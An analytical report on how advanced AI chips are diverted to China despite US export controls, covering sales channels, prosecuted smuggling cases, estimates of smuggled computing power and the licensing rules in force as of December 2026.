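# Diversion Risk and the Allocation of Advanced AI Chips Among Buyers Under Export Controls

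## What the controls cover and how AI chips reach their buyers

The United States restricts who may receive the most powerful AI chips, chiefly to keep them out of China. The companies that sell these chips, above all the American designer Nvidia, have often had more orders than chips, and some of their buyers may pass chips on to China. Redirecting controlled chips to a buyer, place or use that the rules forbid is called diversion. A supplier with 10,000 chips and orders for 15,000 has to leave some orders unfilled. If it refuses a buyer it distrusts, it loses almost nothing when another buyer takes the same chips at the same price, but it loses the whole sale when nobody else wants them.

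The scarcity of the chips at any given moment is harder to establish than sellers' remarks suggest. When Nvidia (2025) reported its results in November 2025, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "cloud GPUs are sold out" (a GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip Nvidia sells for AI). A year later Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, about double that of the same quarter in 2025. By then its commitments to buy parts and factory capacity had reached $390 billion, up from $119 billion six months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia presumably expects to sell nearly everything it can obtain. But we still can't tell from this whether a particular buyer is waiting for a particular chip, and the supplier's choice depends on that.

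### The chips and the rules

An AI accelerator is a chip that performs a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Training an AI model, which means using data to set the billions of numbers inside it, consists mostly of this arithmetic, and so does running the model. Nvidia's GPUs were first made to draw video game graphics, which requires the same kind of parallel calculation.

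An accelerator works only as part of a larger computer. An AI server commonly holds eight accelerators, along with ordinary processors, memory, network links, power supplies and cooling. Nvidia also sells much larger units. *Business*, the opening chapter of its annual report for the year to January 2026, describes a liquid-cooled design that joins 72 GPUs to 36 ordinary processors, and the company's networking equipment can link hundreds of thousands of GPUs into what works as one computer. For export controls, this means that the product crossing a border is usually a server, and the company selling it is usually not the one that designed the chip.

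Washington's stated reason for the restrictions is national security, because advanced AI has military uses. The policy also helps American AI laboratories keep their lead, The Straits Times noted in *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. C4ADS, a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, also cites domestic surveillance. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, its report, describes the same hardware powering systems that track religious and ethnic minorities and political dissidents. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has opposed the restrictions, arguing that they push China to build its own competitive chips.

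The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Its authority covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers inside a foreign country, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Whether a sale needs a licence generally depends on the type of item, the destination, the end use and the end user, meaning the party that finally operates the chips. US law covers Nvidia's chips even when a factory in Taiwan makes them, because they are products of American technology, and it still covers them after the first sale. A Malaysian company that bought its servers lawfully still needs a licence to send them to Shenzhen. BIS imposes civil penalties, and the Justice Department prosecutes people who break the rules knowingly or wilfully.

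The controls date from October 2022. A year later BIS tightened them to cover chips designed to fall just below the original limits, and extended them to countries in the Middle East and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licence requirement, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, a strong chip but not its best, to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS moved such sales from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The administration did not formally withdraw the worldwide rule until November 2026. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that licence requirements for five more countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, replaced it.

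### Measuring computing power

US rules set their thresholds in total processing performance, or TPP. To find a chip's TPP, take the most operations it can perform in a second, in trillions, and multiply by the number of bits in each number it operates on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most researchers use as their reference point, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and 989 × 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. On 8-bit numbers the H100 works twice as fast and each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

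Because TPP multiplies speed by bit length, a designer can't escape the limit by quoting speed at only one precision. TPP leaves out memory, which matters a good deal for running large language models. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but more and faster memory, which makes it the better chip for many tasks.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, and analysts use it to add up different kinds of chips. The older A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, roughly a third of the H100's, so 3,000 A100s come to a little under 1,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025.

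### From the factory to the data centre

Nvidia designs chips but owns no chip factory, so it sends its designs to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which forms the circuits on silicon wafers. The finished processor then goes into a package with stacks of fast memory from companies such as South Korea's SK Hynix. Contract manufacturers mount the packages on boards and test them. Nvidia can account for the chips throughout this process, while they are with contractors it chose and pays.

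Less is known about what happens to AI chips once selling begins. Nvidia sells its data-centre products as complete racks, subsystems, or modules that others build into servers. These products reach end users through four main channels.

In the shortest channel, Nvidia sells directly to a large cloud company, which operates the chips itself in known buildings. The cloud company may still hire an outside integrator to finish the build, and it rents much of the computing power to its own customers. Nvidia therefore knows who runs the machines, but not necessarily who is using them.

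Server makers such as Dell and Super Micro form another channel. They buy GPUs from Nvidia, build them into servers and sell the servers under their own brands, while some Taiwanese manufacturers build to a cloud company's specification. How much Nvidia learns about the end user varies widely. When a server maker fills an order for Microsoft, everyone involved knows where the chips are going. The same server maker may also sell to a neocloud, a newer and smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips. In that case the server maker, not Nvidia, signs the contract, takes the delivery address and collects the payment.

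Distributors are wholesalers that buy from Nvidia or server makers. They sell to the many businesses too small to have an account with either, and to the system integrators that assemble machines for those businesses. A distributor's customer may be another trader, so the distributor may not know where a server ends up.

Resellers buy from any of these companies and sell again, sometimes with no contractual tie to Nvidia. C4ADS reviewed Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted American-designed chips for about $1.7 million, often from regional resellers with no established right to sell Nvidia products. In one contract, a supplier that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor sold four A100s to a state-owned telecommunications institute. The contracts are better evidence of how many intermediaries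 a chip can pass through than of how many chips are diverted. Fifty-six chips is a tiny number compared with Epoch AI's estimate, and a purchase contract doesn't establish when a chip entered China. Some A100s arrived there legally before October 2022.

### How much is sold through each channel

Nvidia's accounts give only a rough picture of how its revenue divides among these four channels, because they do not report revenue by channel. They break it down by type of buyer and by the location of customers' headquarters, and they give the percentage that came from each of the very largest customers without naming them.

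In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google) accounted for $60.1 billion, or 52% of all revenue. Other data-centre buyers, a group that takes in neoclouds, industrial companies and ordinary enterprises, accounted for $47.5 billion, or 41%. The remaining 7% came from what the company calls edge computing. The 52% is best read as a ceiling on direct sales to the biggest clouds, since part of what hyperscalers use reaches them through server makers. The balance between the two groups of data-centre buyers has moved a lot in a short time, as the figures from Nvidia and Tom's Hardware show:

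| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers ($bn) | Other data-centre buyers ($bn) | Others' share of data-centre revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 52% |
| October 2025 | 35.1 | 16.1 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 48.7 | 40.3 | 45% |
| October 2026 | 60.1 | 47.5 | 44% |

Sales to the smaller buyers nearly tripled in the last year of the table. Most of these companies are presumably what they appear to be, and some are large and well known, so the growth isn't evidence of diversion. But it gives Nvidia and its server makers a much larger volume of sales to check outside the handful of cloud companies everyone recognises.

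Nvidia's annual report separates direct customers, who buy from Nvidia, from indirect customers, who buy through them. *Segment Information*, a note to the accounts, lists server makers, distributors, system integrators, cloud companies and AI model makers as direct customers. It lists neoclouds only as indirect customers. One direct customer accounted for 22% of revenue in the year to January 2026 and another for 14%; the year before, no customer had exceeded 12%. The note doesn't name either company, but 22% of Nvidia's $215.9 billion revenue is about $47 billion. That is more than Nvidia received from all its Taiwanese customers together, so the largest customer must be American, either a big cloud company or a server maker.

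By location of headquarters, American customers accounted for 69% of Nvidia's revenue for the year, Taiwanese customers for 20%, and Chinese customers, including those in Hong Kong, for 9%. Customers from all other countries accounted for the remaining 2%, or $4.3 billion. That is far too little to cover what buyers in Europe, Japan, the Gulf states and South-East Asia actually use, so much of what they buy must be recorded as sales to American and Taiwanese intermediaries. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from Taiwanese customers came from end customers in the United States and Europe, but this regional estimate does not identify individual buyers or their addresses. The other 24% could be worth as much as $10 billion.

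### Where the designer loses sight of the chip

On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. He said the diversion happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). That buyer is one step beyond the two categories in the annual report. Huang said Nvidia requires its direct customers to obey the export controls but has very little visibility after that, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*.

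Nvidia can look further down the supply chain when it chooses to. Its staff visited a data-centre site in Malaysia connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that US authorities have been investigating for possible diversion, and Nvidia stopped shipments after they could not open certain boxes. Huang testified that Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The episode suggests that Nvidia could see more of the chain if it tried harder. It also shows that a chip designer with no contract with a distant buyer, or legal power over it, needs that buyer's permission to inspect.

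The law requires more of exporters than Huang described. C4ADS points out that BIS rules oblige them to trace end users down the supply chain, though its researchers also found gaps in enforcement. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) said he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them or would do so. That could be true even if diversion is large, because it covers only what Nvidia believed about its customers, and Huang himself says the smuggling happens further down the supply chain.

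### Diversion and crowding out

Some US policy papers also use "diversion" in a different sense, to mean a sale to one buyer that delays or reduces the supply to another. A clearer name for this is crowding out. If BIS licenses a sale of 10,000 H200s to a company in Beijing, and an American start-up waits three months longer for its order as a result, the sale has crowded out the start-up even though nobody has broken a rule. Diversion can also happen without crowding out, for example if a data centre in Malaysia buys 10,000 chips that no one else wanted and trucks them to China without a licence.

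To find diversion, an investigator has to learn where the chips went, while finding crowding out requires knowing who would otherwise have received them, which depends on order books and factory capacity that outsiders rarely see. BIS addressed crowding out in its January 2026 rule on sales to China, which requires verification that the shipments will not harm supply to American buyers. In his testimony, Huang called diversion unacceptable. On crowding out, he said America should get the most advanced chips first and in greater numbers than any other country.

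A supplier reallocates chips when it refuses a risky buyer and sells the same chips to a safer one. In a tight market, this can affect both the risk of diversion and who has to wait for chips, since the safer buyer might otherwise have waited.

Remote access, the use of chips over a network, is separate from smuggling. A Chinese company that rents computing power from a data centre in Malaysia can use the chips while they stay where the seller delivered them. Until the November 2026 rule, the controls generally depended on where a chip was shipped and much less on who used it, so such a rental could be legal. Counts of smuggled servers therefore leave out any computing power China gains this way.

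## How chips are diverted and how many

In almost every known diversion, someone who may lawfully buy the chips lies to the seller about where they are going, then sends them on to China. The cases differ mainly in who this first buyer is, and have involved American companies, supposed cloud firms in Asia and small resellers. The first buyer is usually the only one a supplier has a chance to refuse. Chinese universities also buy restricted chips, usually through Chinese resellers.

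### American companies that buy and export

A sale between two American companies generally needs no export licence, so a smuggler with a company in Texas or Florida can take delivery in the United States and lie only on the export paperwork.

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation run from Houston, is the best-established example because part of it ended in guilty pleas. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu of Missouri City, Texas, and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s using false shipping papers. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for this.

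In December 2025 the department announced related charges, then unproven, against two other men. Prosecutors accuse Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, of obtaining GPUs through straw purchasers who said the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, Sandkyan, and prepared the GPUs for export as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled GPUs and agreed to have them not mention China.

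Some of the companies exist only on paper. Prosecutors say Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never did any real-estate business (Fox Business, *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*). They accuse four people of using it to send about 400 A100s to China in two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 H200s.

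Earthmade Computer, by contrast, was a California technology company, so its owner, Greg Lui, could buy servers without arousing suspicion. Federal authorities arrested Lui on 1 October 2026. He is charged with conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money over the alleged export of more than $300 million of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Lui and others gave manufacturers false documents naming users in Malaysia and Singapore, then hired freight forwarders to move the servers on to China. Shipments to Malaysia and Singapore needed no licence at the time, so the false documents only had to get the servers to one of those countries.

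One order in the indictment, which has not yet come to trial, shows the pattern. Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes a purchase order to an American manufacturer for 27 H100 servers, at about $7.6 million, and a packing list that shows them going from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, prosecutors say, one of Lui's alleged co-conspirators told a Malaysian government official by email that all 27 had gone to China. They also say Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two Malaysia-based shipping companies.

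In an earlier Californian case, prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 over exports that had allegedly gone on since October 2022. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for locating chips by radio, points out that investigators reconstructed both Californian schemes from shipping and payment records months or years later. Any count of known cases therefore lags well behind the actual smuggling.

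### Supposed cloud companies and data centres

A buyer that looks like a data-centre operator can order far more chips than a trading company can. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how smugglers might exploit this. They set up a cloud provider in a third country, buy large volumes of chips directly from server makers or the chip designer, and reexport a portion. The cloud provider may be a working business that rents out the chips it keeps, so a visitor to its data centre would find servers running for customers.

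The largest alleged cases involve buyers of this type. American prosecutors say people at Super Micro steered $2.5 billion of servers to a company in Southeast Asia that passed many of them to China. The suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, also concern chips it imported for data centres.

Taiwanese prosecutors have described a smaller scheme in much more detail. In August 2026 they charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, one of its most powerful chips. The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe* sets out the allegations. The supposed end user was a Taiwanese company, Flying Tiger. Its owner and general manager allegedly set up a company in Japan as a transit point in February 2025 and later got Flying Tiger onto a list of companies Nvidia had approved to buy its chips, though the indictment does not explain how.

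Flying Tiger then needed to show that it had somewhere to put the servers, because Super Micro's Taiwanese subsidiary required an in-person audit for sales of eight servers or more. Prosecutors say the defendants made it look as though Flying Tiger had leased enough space at a data centre run by Chief Telecom. In September 2025 an Nvidia manager and a Super Micro employee allegedly took colleagues to see the site and hid from them that Flying Tiger had not leased the space. The Nvidia manager then reported to his superiors that the inspection was complete.

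Of the 130 Nvidia B300 servers in a Taiwanese criminal case, 74 reached China. At eight chips per server, they hold 592 chips. Fifty of these servers went through Indonesia, 16 went directly, and eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026). Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56, which carried paperwork for Japan. Stan (2026), in *Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China*, reports that eight defendants are charged with forgery and breach of trust, and the ninth is charged separately over money allegedly siphoned from a distributor. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Super Micro of wrongdoing.

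### Small resellers and Chinese universities

CNAS also describes shell companies that place smaller orders with resellers in various countries and reexport the chips a few at a time. Chinese sellers told reporters of shipments relabelled as tea or toys.

These sellers advertise fairly openly because selling an export-controlled chip is not illegal inside China. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 GPUs per server listing and 400 per listing for separate cards, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call these data patchy and likely unreliable. Sellers have a reason to exaggerate, and several could be offering the same servers.

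Attempts to smuggle chips don't always succeed. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send servers to China through a company in Thailand. Nvidia said the buyers had failed its checks and that it had supplied them no GPUs, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

Some of the final buyers are universities. The 56 chips that C4ADS found in procurement contracts were often part of large orders covering many products and vendors, which makes them hard for American regulators to spot. In one tender, not yet awarded, Shanghai Maritime University sought two A800s (a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China) and ten gaming cards to run a container terminal by remote control. The university has supplied a ship-design institute owned by a state defence manufacturer. In an earlier review of more than 100,000 procurement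 documents for The New York Times, C4ADS also found buyers on the Entity List, the BIS list of organisations that may not receive controlled American goods without a licence.

When a Chinese university buys diverted chips without approaching the supplier in California, the supplier can only turn down the company that first diverted them. That company may appear in the records as a distributor in Malaysia. Adding the university purchases to the smuggled exports would count some chips twice.

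### The allegations behind Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, published the most detailed public estimate in April 2026. The estimate starts from twelve alleged cases in 2024 and 2025, drawn from indictments and journalism. Together they involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent to about 282,000 H100s. The list excludes attempts known to have failed.

Two of the twelve cases account for most of the total. The Super Micro case involves about 141,000 H100-equivalents and the Megaspeed case about 111,000. The other ten add up to roughly 30,000, and the smallest involves a college student with six chips.

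The cases vary as much in the quality of their evidence as in their size. For Hao Global, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips, the number believed to have reached China according to the plea deal. The $160 million in the Justice Department's announcement would buy about 4,600 chips at around $35,000 each, the price implied by Earthmade's order for 27 servers, but that total includes attempted exports and shipments to other places. For Megaspeed, the 50,000 chips are the difference between the 136,000 GPUs it reportedly imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia counted at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has publicly traced those chips to China.

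Epoch AI uses a range of zero to 50,000 chips for Megaspeed. For Super Micro, it uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers, because the indictment explicitly places only $510 million of them in China. It then lowers its estimate slightly further to account for false or overstated reports, assuming the reporting is about 80% accurate.

As a rough calculation, three-quarters of the Super Micro total is about 106,000 H100-equivalents, half of the Megaspeed total is about 55,000, and the other cases add 30,000. That makes 191,000, and 80% of it is about 153,000. The public evidence therefore supports a figure a little over half the headline 282,000, before any allowance for undetected smuggling.

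### How much goes undetected

To allow for unseen smuggling, Epoch AI divides by a detection rate, the share of all diverted computing power that has come to light:

total diverted = credible allegations ÷ detection rate

Its median estimate of the rate is about 25%. It gives the 90% interval as 10% to 80% in the main text but as 10% to 60% in a note. The table applies these rates to both the raw allegations and the discounted figure of 153,000.

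| Detection rate | Total from 282,000 alleged | Total from 153,000 after discounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2,820,000 | 1,530,000 |
| 25% | 1,128,000 | 612,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |

The discounted column is close to Epoch AI's result from this part of its model, a median of about 530,000 with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The discrepancy between 60% and 80% affects the bottom of the range but barely changes the middle. Moving from 80% to 10% multiplies the total by eight, and nothing else in the calculation affects the total nearly as much.

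The detection rate is mostly a guess. Epoch AI based its estimate on detection rates for other offences, chiefly tax evasion (which it puts at 25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that the rate should be fairly high because investigators who catch a repeat smuggler will also find records of earlier shipments that were never intercepted. That seems right, and it is roughly what happened with Earthmade.

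But Earthmade also shows how much can stay hidden. Prosecutors say it was taking in large sums in 2024, yet it does not appear on a list compiled in April 2026. At the price of that one order, the full $300 million would have bought about 8,500 H100s. This is only a guide to the scale, because the indictment also covers other chips. Adding 8,500 to the 282,000 would raise the total by 3%.

Reaching the median would take many such cases. At a 25% detection rate, the discounted allegations imply another 460,000 H100-equivalents that nobody has reported. The ten smaller cases on the list average about 3,000 each, so that would take about 150 more like them, or several more schemes as big as the one alleged at Super Micro. Either is possible. A very large scheme seems harder to hide, but BIS had put a hold on shipments to Super Micro's customer long before the public heard about it.

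### Counting the sellers in China

Epoch AI's other method multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors in July 2024 and The New York Times nearly 100 shops a month later, with some orders for 200 or 300 chips and one for 2,000. Based on reports like these, Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, when there was less reporting. It assumes each dealer sells between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

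The geometric midpoints of those 2024 ranges are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers and the rest go straight to the companies that use them, which brings the total to about 145,000. The full simulation gives a higher total because a few very large dealers can outsell all the others. The Financial Times reported that a single dealer sold almost $400 million of hardware during the months in 2025 when Washington blocked the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, so Epoch AI raised its ceiling for those months.

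This method gives a median of about 700,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI then averages random draws from the two models, weighting the one built on allegations more heavily, to get its published median of 660,000, with an interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Averaging the two models makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The bottom of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the bottom of either model's interval because a low draw from one model is usually averaged with a middling draw from the other. That would be reasonable if the models' errors were unrelated, but five of the twelve alleged cases are in both models, and the Financial Times may have been describing some of the same servers as the Super Micro indictment. An analyst who didn't know which model was closer to the truth would keep an interval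 about as wide as the originals.

### Why the other estimates agree

CNAS and ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, have published the main alternatives to Epoch AI's figure. CNAS's figure covers only 2024 and counts chips of any kind. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which the analyst Aqib Zakaria wrote after the Super Micro charges of March 2026, counts H100-equivalents through 2025.

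| Estimate | Period | Median | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | through 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates do not independently confirm one another. Zakaria took the CNAS figure for 2024, treated its 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100-equivalents, and added 312,000 for 2025 from a simulation similar to CNAS's. Epoch AI based its dealer model on CNAS's and used CNAS's ranges for dealers and sales. All three also rely on largely the same newspaper investigations, so an error in that reporting would push every estimate in the same direction.

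The estimates are also sensitive to single cases. Zakaria's median for 2025 was 240,000 before the Super Micro charges, and news of the charges raised it by 30%.

Most of the remaining gap between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI comes from the assumed mix of chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, and one Blackwell B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Without this weighting, Epoch AI's total is 466,000 chips, only about a quarter higher than the CNAS and ChinaTalk figures combined.

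The smuggled share of China's computing power also depends on what the total includes. Epoch AI's median estimate is about a third, excluding chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Zakaria's estimate is 16% of 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but that total includes about a million that Chinese users access remotely. Without those, the share rises to about 25%.

### What the trade records show

In a September report on restricted Nvidia chips, C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, together worth about $13.4 million. At $35,000 a chip, that is fewer than 400 H100s. Even with the 56 chips bought by universities, the total is less than a thousandth of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS worked from documents and did not try to estimate what they miss.

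C4ADS's method explains most of the difference. C4ADS counted only chips explicitly named in the records it could get, and its procurement records covered about six months. The count misses H100s declared as generic computer parts, which is how prosecutors say Gong's associates declared them. It also excludes the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed reportedly imported, which C4ADS examined separately when looking into who owns the company. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

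The shipments found were oddly concentrated. According to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, one Hong Kong importer handled $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, about two-thirds of the $13.4 million total. Some records lacked weights or freight costs and gave suspiciously round values. Other shipments may be innocent, since Vietnam has chip-testing plants and a chip can cross several borders before anyone installs it.

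National trade statistics suggest that diversion is much larger. Writing for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, since smugglers have much more reason to lie to Malaysian customs than to Chinese customs. If the $3.2 billion difference were all AI servers, it would amount to between 90,000 H100-equivalents, at the Earthmade price, and 180,000, at the ratio of computing power to price in the Super Micro case.

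This is probably the best check on the other estimates, because it doesn't rely on journalists or prosecutors finding a case. It is still weak evidence about any particular server, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for reasons unrelated to diversion, such as when one records where goods were made and the other records their next stop. The category also includes servers with no restricted chips.

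### Estimates that reach into 2026

Figures for 2026 are scarcer and less precise. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The estimate excludes the weaker chips that Nvidia designed to comply with the rules. SemiAnalysis also says that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion.

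Converting 1.5 gigawatts of power into a number of chips requires some guesswork. If the figure covers only the rated power of the chips, it would be about 2.1 million H200s at 700 watts each, or 1.5 million B200s at 1,000 watts. The H200s would be equivalent to 2.1 million H100s and the B200s to nearly 3.8 million, both above the top of Epoch AI's interval for the end of 2025. If the figure also covers the rest of the servers and their cooling, as data-centre figures often do, these numbers could fall by about half. SemiAnalysis has not published the number of chips or the split between models, so it's hard to say how far it disagrees with Epoch AI.

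In *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) suggests that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. This is close to the roughly 53% that Zakaria's figures imply. But Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so the agreement is again weaker evidence than it appears.

The Taiwanese case shows that diversion continued into 2026, since prosecutors date the sale of the first 40 servers to early that year. The 592 chips equal about 1,500 H100-equivalents if a B300 counts roughly the same as a B200. That is too few to show whether smuggling rose or fell, and rule changes could have increased or reduced it. Approved sales of the H200 gave some Chinese buyers a legal alternative, while the most powerful chips remained off limits.

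### Which buyers look risky

By volume, most alleged diversion involves large buyers that present themselves as data-centre operators. Super Micro's customer and Megaspeed account for nearly 90% of the 282,000 H100-equivalents. Part of this must reflect detection, since investigators are more likely to notice 50,000 missing chips than 50. But matching two buyers of that size would take a very large number of small resellers, and a supplier with limited staff would probably do better to examine a few big orders closely than to spread the same effort over hundreds of small ones.

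Still, most data-centre buyers are probably honest. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up only about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That total includes everything the hyperscalers own, so the share among young cloud companies in Southeast Asia could be much higher. Calculating it would require figures for total sales to these companies, which nobody has published.

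A buyer's address alone is a poor guide to whether it will divert chips. Hao Global, Janford Realtor and Earthmade all bought as American companies, and Flying Tiger was Taiwanese and on Nvidia's approved list. A more useful sign is a mismatch between the servers a company orders and the space it has to run them. American prosecutors say that Super Micro's customer couldn't have stored or used the quantities it was buying, and Taiwanese prosecutors say that Flying Tiger had never leased the room it needed. This sign is much less useful for small resellers, which don't need a data centre because they sell the servers on.

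## Deciding which sales need a licence

A seller can need a licence even when nothing about the buyer looks suspicious. As of December 2026, anyone selling an AI chip or server has to work out whether the rules cover the product, which country it is going to, where the buyer's ultimate parent is based, and who will use the data centre. A covered product can need a licence because of its destination, the parent's location or the data centre's users, so a sale to a safe country may still require one. The Entity List also applies. In November the Trump administration added a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese internet company Alibaba and several Megaspeed affiliates to the list, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

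### The chip

BIS controls a data-centre chip if its TPP is 4,800 or more. It also controls chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their performance density is 5.92 or more, as Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules* explains. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. BIS added this test in 2023 so that buyers could not avoid the limit by using more, smaller chips. A chip with a TPP of 2,400 and an area of 400 square millimetres has a density of 6, so the rules cover it even though its TPP is half the main limit.

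Nvidia's recent data-centre chips are well above these limits. The controls still apply after a foreign factory builds the chips into a server.

### The destination

BIS sorts countries into groups, which determine whether a sale needs a licence and how BIS begins its review. Under a presumption of denial, BIS expects to refuse unless the applicant persuades it otherwise, and under a presumption of approval, it expects to approve unless it finds a reason to refuse. The table combines the country groups in Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) with the changes described in A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

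| Destination | Licence needed? | How BIS begins its review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes | Yes | Presumption of denial; case by case for some weaker chips going to China or Macau |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Yes, unless the recipient is US-headquartered | Case by case |
| United Arab Emirates | Yes, unless the US has approved the parties in advance | Presumption of approval |
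| Certain other countries (in 2023 these included Saudi Arabia and Vietnam) | Yes | Presumption of approval |
| Most other countries, including Japan | No | |

BIS introduced the licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which it released on 16 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it took effect before the public had commented on it, on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register as document 2026-23529. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. On 5 December, the BIS home page had answers to common questions and reporting instructions, but no amendment.

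BIS chose the five countries because it sees a higher than normal risk of diversion there. When it reviews an application, it considers US national security and foreign policy, how well the country's own export controls work, and how far its government cooperates on enforcement, according to The National Law Review (2026). Much of this is outside the buyer's control, so BIS could refuse a licence for a sale to a careful Malaysian company because it has a low opinion of Malaysia's customs service.

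The requirement would have made the scheme alleged at Earthmade harder to carry out, because BIS would have seen the names of the supposed users before the servers left. Smugglers can still try countries that aren't on the list, although the commerce secretary can add more.

A sale to the five countries needs no licence if the end user, or the company taking final delivery, has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. The seller must instead report each such sale to BIS by the first business day of the following month. The report lists the parties, their ultimate parents, any additional end users, and the destination, product, TPP, quantity and date.

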